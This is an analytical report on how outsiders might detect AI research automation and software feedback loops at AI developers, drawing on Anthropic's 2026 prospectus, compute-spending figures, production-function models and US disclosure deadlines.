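Capital spending is hardest to interpret at companies that both develop AI and own data centres. Meta buys chips for its AI lab and for the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and outside estimates put the split at roughly half and half in mid-2025. Later that year Meta began to favour the lab, which outsiders learned mainly from Mark Zuckerberg's promises of compute and the enormous pay he offered researchers. Meta also signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and the AI cloud CoreWeave, so its capital expenditure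 doesn't cover all the compute it uses.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. That share serves business users of Google's Gemini models and outside customers, including Anthropic, so Alphabet's spending can rise because a competitor of its own AI lab needs more chips. Alphabet doesn't publish how it divides the rest between DeepMind and internal systems such as recommendations.

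Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents running at that point. If it had moved 5% of them from recommendations to DeepMind's research, the researchers would have gained 200,000, more than a tenth of OpenAI's total. Neither Alphabet's capital expenditure nor the share going to its cloud business would have changed.

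## What do a developer's own public filings reveal?

Alphabet could move chips into DeepMind's research without changing any figure it publishes. An independent developer's accounts are more informative because its compute costs aren't mixed with those of a search engine or cloud business. Anthropic is the only leading American developer to have published a full prospectus of its own.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 and its amendments include financial statements, from which outsiders can work out what the company spent on compute and roughly how much of that went to research. The risk factors section has a few sentences about AI speeding up the company's research, and these revealed more about research automation than the financial statements did.

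### Where $8.9 billion of compute went

Anthropic recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to research and development and that an estimated share of less than a third, or under $3.0 billion, went to serving customers. The other $6 billion or so was mostly, and perhaps entirely, for research.

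Before the filing, outsiders had to guess at this split and could be badly wrong. PitchBook (2026) estimated from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter, but it had apparently counted all compute as a cost of serving customers. Downing's figures put compute for customers at less than 19% of revenue in the first half, so the margin was probably much higher than 44%, even after other direct costs such as payments to resellers.

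Research also seems to have taken a growing share of the compute. Epoch AI estimates from The Information's reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and $2.7 billion, about 40% of the total, on serving customers. The prospectus broadly supports the $6.8 billion total. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), compute cost 160% of 2025 revenue, or about $7.3 billion.

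The share of compute that served customers therefore fell from about 40% to less than a third while sales grew rapidly. This is consistent with research automation, but also with customers becoming cheaper to serve. In 2025 Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar of compute that served customers, and in the first half of 2026 it earned more than $5. Compute that customers didn't need was available for research, whether by humans or AI systems. The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion from a gross margin, which can include costs other than compute.

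The reported split doesn't show how much research compute went to training new models, to experiments that test ideas, and to AI agents that write code or do research for Anthropic's staff. Spending on agents would be the most direct measure of research automation. Total research spending can't substitute for it, because Anthropic could have spent $6 billion on research compute without using any agents.

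The quarterly figures show how quickly total costs grew. The table combines compute figures from the research firm Sacra with revenue and operating results from Rijo and from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating expenses | Compute as a share of operating expenses |
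|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | 53% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | 53% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | 56% |

Compute's share of operating expenses was fairly steady, but its share of revenue varied much more, mostly because of the jump in sales in the second quarter and the premium for short-term compute in the third.

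Sales growth also distorts revenue per employee, although that ratio looks like better evidence of automation. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. The company's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the ratio would have risen steeply unless headcount had grown just as fast.

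### Two measures of research automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose two measures that would give outsiders better evidence of a developer's internal progress. One is how the developer divides its compute among each stage of training, experiments, testing models, running models for its own staff and agents, and running them for customers. If internal use grows faster than customer use, research automation becomes a more likely explanation than ordinary company growth.

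The other measure is the capital share of research spending, which should rise as AI takes over paid human work. As a percentage, it is:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending, including pay, compute and other costs × 100

In a rough calculation for Anthropic, the capital share varies widely with the assumed research payroll. The company had about $8.0 billion of operating expenses other than compute in the first half of 2026, including researchers' pay and marketing. If a quarter of that was for research, the capital share was 75% ($6 billion ÷ ($6 billion + $2 billion)). If half was, the share was 60%, and if all of it was, 43%. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out staff costs in its 2025 figures for Anthropic.

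Even an exact capital share would be ambiguous. Chan and colleagues point out that it could rise because of larger training runs, changes in the price of compute or waste. The next table starts from the 75% case, with an invented split of the $6 billion, and shows three changes that would each raise the share to 82%.

| | Training runs | Experiments | AI agents | Staff and other | Capital share | Agents' share of research computation |
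|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | 75% | 17% |
| Agents do more of the research | $3 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 82% | 44% |
| One larger training run | $6 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | 82% | 11% |
| Compute costs 50% more | $4.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | 82% | 17% |

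The capital share is the same in the last three rows, but the agents' share of computation differs. The distribution of compute is the better measure here because it is based on calculations, not dollars, so a price rise alone does not affect it. It also shows changes within a fixed budget. If the developer at the starting point cut training from $3 billion to $1 billion and spent the difference on agents, the capital share would stay at 75%, while the agents' share of computation would rise from 17% to 50%.

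Both measures could also miss research automation. If the agents cost a quarter as much to run and the developer had them do four times as much work for the same $1 billion, neither percentage would change. In the second row of the table, if competition for researchers also pushed the staff bill from $2 billion to $3 billion, the capital share would return to 75%. This is realistic because Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, while some steps still depend on people.

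Anthropic's third quarter is an example of the price problem. Excluding the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, which is unrelated to research, compute rose from 53% of operating expenses in the second quarter to 64% in the third. But about half of the third-quarter compute bill was for the costly short-term capacity. If that capacity cost twice as much as usual, the same amount of compute at ordinary prices would have been only 57% of expenses, and price would explain about seven points of the 11-point increase.

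Anthropic's second-quarter bill was probably unusually low. Analytics Drift, a newsletter, notes that SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June while Anthropic was moving onto SpaceX's data centre. An outsider comparing the two quarters could be misled, because the bill in the other quarter was inflated.

Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their measures are lagging indicators because they record automation that has already happened. By the time the figures look worrying, "the window for potential interventions may have narrowed considerably". The measures could also understate a sudden change. AI might do almost all research tasks while one human activity, such as choosing the overall direction, still limited the pace of research. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress but barely change either percentage.

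### What Anthropic wrote about its own research

Anthropic's October prospectus carried the standard cover warning that its contents were "not complete and may be changed". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic rewrote the passage on faster research twice in 15 days.

On October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it might soon meet a threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

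Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects, as much AI progress in one year as it would normally make in two. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the speed-up. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following only those would have missed the determination. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the determination concerns the company's whole course of research.

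Outside evidence suggests that Anthropic was already close to the threshold by the summer. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, which means that a year of work produces almost what would normally take two years. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

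Anthropic's incentives affect how far the determination should move an outsider's opinion. The company was about to sell shares, and investors might pay more for a company whose AI improves itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to develop self-improving AI. Companies also tend to put too many warnings in their risk factors, because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk.

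On the other hand, the determination is awkward for Anthropic because its policy lists what it plans to do at the threshold, including recording critical development activity and using AI to watch for concerning behaviour by both employees and AI systems. It would have been easier to keep writing that it might meet the threshold soon. METR's calculation also supports the claim that progress had sped up, although it concerns an earlier date. The determination is therefore much stronger evidence of research automation than a large chip order is, since many companies that are not automating their research place large orders, but few of them would make this claim.

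Its main weakness is that outsiders can't check the forecasts behind it. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts of measurements for future models. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects that acceleration.

### Could more compute explain the acceleration?

Outsiders can use Anthropic's accounts to examine one alternative explanation, that progress sped up because the company was buying more compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4 times a year, compared with 3 times at OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar rate, with $18.8 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

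Growth that large isn't new. Huxiu's figures imply that Anthropic's compute spending rose from about $0.43 billion in 2023, more than ten times its revenue that year, to $7.3 billion in 2025. That is a 17-fold rise in two years, or about fourfold a year.

This steady growth matters if, as Amodei suggests, each doubling of research compute adds about the same improvement. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, which would produce steady progress. To double that pace through compute alone, Anthropic would need four doublings a year, or 16-fold growth. The annual figures show no growth close to that, which slightly strengthens the case that something else, such as AI doing more of the research, sped up its progress.

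The evidence is slight because these totals include compute for customers, and the rule about doublings may not hold. Better ideas from human researchers or a larger staff could also have contributed. Spending grew faster during 2026, nearly tripling between the first quarter and the third. Even if the $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost twice the usual price, the quantity of compute would have roughly doubled in those six months. If Anthropic's progress speeds up again in 2027, outsiders will find it harder to rule out compute as the cause.

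The gap between Anthropic's growth rate and OpenAI's is weak evidence of which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic started from a smaller base, and its revenue was growing much faster than its compute bill.

### How much outsiders can see of the other developers

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook. OpenAI's prospectus is not yet public, so outsiders have had to rely on testimony and leaks. For example, the journalist Ed Zitron reported the company's leaked 2025 accounts, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that the Financial Times verified them.

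Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is triple the 2025 amount, so OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025, half of its $34 billion in costs. Compute made up a similar share of Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026, at 53%. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast that its data centre capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025.

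These leaked figures let outsiders estimate OpenAI's total compute nearly as well as Anthropic's. But a leak covers only one point in time, and outsiders don't know when the next one will come. Anthropic now has to publish results every quarter because it listed its shares in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). For the payroll side of the capital share, outsiders can follow hiring at both companies through Epoch AI's daily archive of their job postings. A fall in research vacancies might suggest that AI was replacing researchers, but a tight budget or a change of plan could equally explain it.

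xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, so outsiders can read regular accounts from its parent company. Those accounts also cover rockets and satellites, and SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic as well as using it for its own AI. The rent shows what a competitor pays for some of the chips. It doesn't show what xAI does with the rest, and xAI could give up capacity to Anthropic, or take it back, for reasons unrelated to its research.

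Google DeepMind's computing resources are even harder to estimate, although Alphabet has published quarterly accounts for years. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025. That range spans 1.5 million, almost as many as OpenAI's entire stock of 1.7 million at the time. It is so wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses. Outsiders can therefore know less about a developer inside a large public company than about a private one whose documents leak.

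Governments could make this less uneven by confidentially collecting the distribution of compute and the capital share from every developer, as Chan and colleagues recommend. This should not be too difficult, because developers already track their compute closely and separate it from staff pay in their accounts. Publishing the figures would be a greater problem, particularly the distribution of compute, because competitors could learn from it how much compute a developer has and how productive its research is.

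Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the figures as industry-wide totals, which would protect those secrets but could hide the most important case, a sharp change at one company. Suppose five developers of equal size each devote 17% of their research computation to AI agents, and one of them raises its share to 44%. The industry average rises by only about five points, to 22%. A government would need each company's figures to see which one had changed.

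It would also need a way to check them. A developer might understate its automation for fear that the government would intervene, and no auditor yet certifies how much computation its AI agents use. Chan and colleagues propose that independent organizations corroborate the companies' results, or collect the data themselves under a standard method.

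## Would a software feedback loop on fixed hardware change purchases at all?

A software feedback loop needs no new chips, so outsiders could miss it even with a complete list of the developer's purchases. But the developer might want more chips anyway. Once AI makes research labour cheap, experiments are likely to become the scarce part of research, and they need compute. How much more compute the developer would want depends on how well extra research labour can substitute for it.

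### What cheap research labour does to the value of compute

Economists often use a formula called a production function to describe how two inputs combine to produce an output. A common one, applied here to AI research, is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is human or AI research labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, so a developer short of chips can add researchers instead. If ρ is below 0, research needs both, and no amount of labour can push Y above a certain ceiling while compute stays fixed.

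The marginal product of compute is the increase in Y from a small addition to K. To find it, raise both sides of the formula to the power ρ, which gives Y^ρ = αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ. Then differentiate with respect to K, keeping L constant:

ρY^(ρ−1) × (marginal product) = αρK^(ρ−1)

Dividing both sides by ρY^(ρ−1) leaves

marginal product of compute = αK^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ)

If K is fixed, labour can affect the value of extra compute only through Y. More labour raises Y, and the exponent 1 − ρ is positive whenever ρ is below 1. Extra compute therefore becomes more valuable as research labour grows, unless the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1).

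The table shows an example with α = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2. Labour, pace and the value of extra compute all start at 1.

| Research labour | Pace of progress | Value of extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| 100,000 | 19.9 | 36 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 64 |

When AI has multiplied research labour by ten, progress is 2.8 times as fast as before, less than a tenth of its ceiling of 32. An extra unit of compute is then 3.4 times as valuable as at the start, while an extra researcher contributes only about a fifth as much. The developer therefore has an incentive to buy chips well before it reaches the compute limit. The incentive is large, because the developer would need ten times as much compute to bring the value of an extra unit back to its starting level.

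The early incentive to buy compute barely depends on ρ within the range economists usually find. For any ρ between 0 and −1, ten times the labour makes compute 3.2 to 3.5 times as valuable. ρ mostly changes how far the developer could get without buying anything. Progress can at most double at ρ = −1 but has no ceiling at ρ = 0.

These values are in units of research progress, but the developer pays for chips in dollars. It will order chips only if the faster progress is worth at least their price.

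### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and labour substitute for each other at AI developers. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by more than doubling the compute they use per employee, they must find it fairly easy to replace one with the other. The size of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one makes the other less useful.

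Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first used total research compute. The second used the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, which assumes researchers need to test ideas at that scale.

| Data used | σ for research compute and labour | σ for near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
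| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The results conflict because compute became much cheaper while models became much larger. Companies shifted spending from labour towards compute as the price of compute fell, which suggests they could substitute one for the other. But the cost of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all.

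The data can't determine which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu did not have annual figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute always grows in proportion to training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data can't show the effect of changing it.

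Even the ratio for 2024 is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and that experiments used the rest. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the two results, but a change in the ratio over the decade could bias both.

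The first estimate has its own problems. If total research compute were the right measure, accounting for training compute should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when compute prices were calculated differently. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

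The two estimates imply very different purchasing decisions. A σ of 2.58 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.61. With equal weights, ten times the labour would then make progress 4.6 times as fast and compute only 1.8 times as valuable, with no ceiling on progress. If σ were zero, ten times the labour would not speed up progress until the developer bought more compute, so the developer would have to order it immediately or give up the benefit.

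The better a software feedback loop can run on fixed hardware, the less reason it gives the developer to buy more chips, and the harder the loop is for outsiders to detect from purchases.

### How late could the compute limit come?

The best-known argument that the loop could run for a long time comes from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Critics had borrowed an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) is about 0.7, which corresponds to a substitution parameter (ρ) of about −0.4. With equal weights on the two inputs, that would limit AI software progress to about six times its current pace. Estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the current pace.

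Davidson thinks these figures overstate how much compute restricts progress. A ceiling below ten seems implausible to him, given what a vast number of excellent researchers could do with today's chips. They would have more options than a washing machine factory has, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, testing ideas on smaller models and improving every part of the software.

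The manufacturing estimates also come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas a software feedback loop could increase research labour by many factors of ten. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. And better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer can run more experiments on the same chips.

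Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute limits probably would not stop the loop early, but they could stop it after research labour had grown by several factors of ten. He puts the chance of an enormous software-driven advance despite compute limits at 10% to 40%.

His argument makes a late ceiling plausible, but a shortage of compute can slow research well before the ceiling is reached. When labour has grown a thousandfold, the formula gives a pace of 32 at ρ = 0 and only 10 at ρ = −0.2. The shortage has by then cut the developer's potential speed by two thirds, and compute is nearly 17 times as valuable as at the start. The developer therefore has a strong reason to want more chips, even though its research is still accelerating.

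*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives a reason to expect scarcity sooner. Josephson's team reviewed past improvements in language models and separated those that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. On a small model, three improvements of the first kind together helped as much as a 3.5-fold increase in compute. The biggest improvements of the second kind, above all the transformer design behind modern language models, helped as much as a 10- to 50-fold increase or more. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to this second group.

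Researchers would have struggled to find such ideas through small experiments, because the ideas often looked useless or even harmful at that scale. Josephson grants that the middle-sized experiments at leading developers may be big enough to reveal them. His test model had only 165 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), and the work did not cover training methods applied after the initial training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also treats such scale-dependent improvements as a compute bottleneck that some earlier analyses of the feedback loop left out.

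Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute, multiplied by training compute. Once algorithm quality exceeds training compute, improving it further has no effect on capability. Doubling the compute would then quadruple capability, provided the algorithms were good enough to use it. If a software feedback loop pushed algorithm quality past that point, the developer would need more chips to turn the extra algorithmic improvements into better models.

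Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute limits mixed. They tentatively conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They don't know whether experiments will need that much, because researchers can already predict some results from very small tests and may get better at it.

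### AI researchers need chips too

The compute discussed so far is for experiments, but automated researchers also run on chips, which gives the developer a second reason to buy them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out a common way of modelling this, in which the amount of AI research labour is the compute devoted to it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the developer doubles its compute, it can double its AI researchers as well as its experiments.

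Automation increases the incentive to buy compute in the worked case. Before automation, 1% more compute raised the pace of progress by 0.5%, because it added experiments but no people. Once labour has grown tenfold and nearly all of it is AI, 1% more compute adds about 1.7% of the original pace through experiments and another 1.1% through extra researchers, for a total of 2.8%, more than five times the original benefit.

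Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows when a shortage of AI researchers would be the main problem. The model leaves out compute for experiments and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do per unit of compute. A gain in capability adds tasks but no chips, so the AI has less compute for each task.

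Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run AI that does the work of another 9,000. Its total research effort can't be more than that of 10,000 people, even if AI can eventually do every task. To exceed that limit, the developer must make its AI more efficient or buy more chips.

Tadepalli estimates that capability has been improving easily fast enough to sustain the loop, while efficiency has been improving at close to the minimum rate needed. In simulations across the plausible range of each input, both improved fast enough 49% of the time, and only capability did in another 37%. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are too poor to support one and estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

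In the 37% of simulations where efficiency lagged, AI could take over more and more research tasks, but the developer would not have enough compute to run it. Ordering more chips would be the obvious remedy. In the 49%, better software would supply the extra researchers, so the developer could manage without ordering chips.

But AI researchers may not stay scarce for long. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The company would then probably want its next chips for experiments.

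Outsiders don't know how much of their compute AI developers already use to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending this takes up, and guess that it is still low. OpenAI has disclosed how fast one part of this use grew, but not how large it is. According to *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the share of OpenAI's research compute running AI for its own coding rose 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

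If a developer's software feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress fades unless the developer keeps adding people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if research productivity rose by at least 15% for each one-point gain on an index of AI capability. They put the actual figure since early 2025 at about 9%, using a survey of Anthropic engineers that they think overstates the benefit. Above the 15% threshold, they expect the returns to buying compute and data to be high, which would encourage still more investment.

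### Past gains in efficiency came with higher spending

Better software could still reduce orders by letting developers do the same work with fewer chips. Many commentators predicted this when DeepSeek trained a strong model with unusually little compute. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that algorithmic progress would raise spending on compute instead.

He gave two reasons. Under what he calls the performance effect, better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the developer gets a better model from the same compute. Under the substitution effect, customers can afford more AI as it gets cheaper and can use it in place of other things, such as human labour. If software halves the compute needed for a task and customers then ask for three times as many tasks, total compute use rises by half. If they ask for only 50% more tasks, it falls by a quarter.

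Barnett points out that the compute a language model needs in its main training phase to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year. Over the same era, spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold. Amodei has described the same pattern from inside the industry, in a passage that Josephson quotes: "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

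The history of ordinary computers supports the argument less well. As computing became vastly cheaper, American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. It then fell as a share of the economy, perhaps because most customers had the machines they needed. Barnett accepts that AI spending could level off in the same way if AI stayed at roughly the level of chatbots. He doubts that this will happen, because AI that replaced human workers could compete for the 60% of American GDP that goes to labour, compared with the roughly 0.6% that went to computing hardware.

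His data refute the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending on compute, but they don't show how much of the increase the algorithms caused, since investors might have put more money into AI anyway. The figures also cover a whole industry over many years, so they can't show whether one developer would change its orders within months of a research breakthrough.

The substitution effect would be weaker if the developer kept its best models to itself. Customers can't buy more of a model they don't know exists, though the developer could still use the new methods to cut the price of its older ones. If it didn't, only the performance effect would remain.

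### How a developer could manage without an order

A developer that wanted more research compute would probably start with the chips it already had. If customers and researchers each used half of its compute, moving a tenth of the total from customers to research would give the researchers 20% more.

Taking compute from customers would not work for long at Anthropic, where research already used more than two thirds of the compute in the first half of 2026. Turning away every customer would have increased its research compute by less than 50%. Each dollar of compute serving customers also brought in more than $5 of revenue, so diverting it would have cost far more than renting a replacement. Moving compute within the research budget, for example from large training runs to AI researchers, loses no sales. The 100-fold increase at OpenAI was a shift of this kind.

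Better software also frees compute directly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company used GPT‑5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs its models on chips. Together with related improvements, this cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller helper model that drafts text for it, which increased the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

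If a developer used half its compute to serve customers and half for research, cutting the compute needed to serve customers by 20% would free a tenth of the total. Giving all of that to research would increase research compute by 20% without turning any customers away. At OpenAI, customers may have absorbed much of the saving, since the company wrote that demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity.

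That shortage is another reason a stronger incentive might not change orders. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company could have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. A developer that is already buying every chip it can get may value the next one 3.4 times as much and still be unable to buy more. It could offer a higher price or sign for capacity several years away, but neither would help its researchers immediately unless someone else gave up compute.

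New chips might also arrive too late to matter. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and a fast feedback loop might be over by then. This is why economic models of the loop usually leave out purchases. Ord treats compute as roughly constant because it would grow much more slowly than software, and Tadepalli does so because developers are unlikely to add new compute to the loop in so short a time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also keeps compute constant in its simulation. The researchers assumed fixed compute to find out what software could do alone, so their models aren't predictions that developers would stop ordering chips.

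Long delivery times could even be a reason to order early. A developer that expected its loop to slow down at the compute limit would want new chips to arrive around then. In the worked case, extra compute near the limit is worth up to 64 times as much as at the start. The developer would therefore have to sign the contract while its research was still speeding up on the old hardware, and outsiders might see the order before the loop reached the limit.

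A large order could bankrupt the developer if the expected gains didn't turn into revenue, so it would need to be confident about the loop before placing one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI links data centre investment to growth milestones and commits money in stages as demand appears. If OpenAI kept strictly to this stated policy, a research breakthrough would affect its orders only after it had affected sales.

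A developer seems most likely to place an early order if it has plenty of cash, has already moved what compute it can spare, and has AI researchers waiting for experiments to finish. A developer with little cash, whose software is quickly becoming more efficient, might order nothing extra for some time.

### A 20% jump looks like two months of growth

Even if the loop did lead to extra orders, outsiders might not notice them against the normal growth of the industry. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, according to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Suppose a developer's orders also triple every year and a software feedback loop makes it order 20% more than it otherwise would have. Orders growing at the usual rate would reach the same level after *t* years, where

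3^*t* = 1.2, so *t* = ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.17 years, or two months.

An outsider would therefore see the expected trend arrive two months early. The same pattern could appear if a supplier finished a building ahead of schedule or if the developer signed a contract in June instead of August.

The faster a developer is growing, the easier it is to miss a jump of a given size. The table shows how many months ahead of its trend the jump would make the developer appear.

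| Extra orders | Orders double yearly | Orders triple yearly | Orders quadruple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 months | 1.0 month | 0.8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 months | 2.0 months | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 4.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 100% | 12.0 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months |

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so even doubling its orders would bring forward only six months of growth.

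Rounding alone could hide a 20% jump in OpenAI's published capacity figures, which are 0.6 gigawatts for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. If the company rounded both to one decimal place, capacity in 2025 could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 3.5 times its 2024 level. The top of that range is about 25% above the bottom.

A lasting change in the growth rate would be easier to detect than a single jump, but it would take time to build up. If a developer's orders began to quadruple each year instead of tripling, they would be only 15% above the old trend after six months and 33% above it after a year. Savings from better software could offset part of this increase. Freeing a tenth of a developer's compute would meet about one month's growth in its needs, so it might delay some orders by a month while the loop gave it a reason to place others early.

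Real orders don't follow a smooth trend. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew 4.9-fold in the first half of 2026. If a feedback loop had added 20% to the June total, the increase would have been 5.8-fold. No outsider had a forecast precise enough to predict one figure rather than the other.

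## How soon would outsiders see a change?

Even an order big enough to stand out takes time to become public. The detection lag is the time from a change inside a developer to its first public trace. In that time, the developer has to notice that its research has sped up, decide to buy more compute, sign a contract or sell shares, and disclose the deal (unless a supplier does so first). US law sets deadlines only for disclosure, and they mostly run from a signature or the end of an accounting period.

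Even a company that measures its own progress may be slow to notice a change. Anthropic disclosed on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster research. METR thought Anthropic might have met it by a date almost four months earlier.

Deciding and signing can be much quicker if someone has spare capacity. Anthropic's usage roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and it announced its deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 on May 6, 36 days after the quarter ended. A contract for an unbuilt data centre would probably take longer, because lenders and builders also have to agree.

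### US disclosure deadlines

| Filing | Who has to file | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Form D (private share sale) | Most companies that sell shares privately | 15 days after the first investor makes a binding commitment |
| Form 8-K (major event) | Companies that already report to the SEC | Usually four business days after the event |
| Form 10-Q (quarterly report) | The same companies | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends |
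| Form 10-K (annual report) | The same companies | 60, 75 or 90 days after the year ends |
| Prospectus first submitted in confidence | Companies preparing to sell shares to the public | 15 days before they start presenting the offer to investors |

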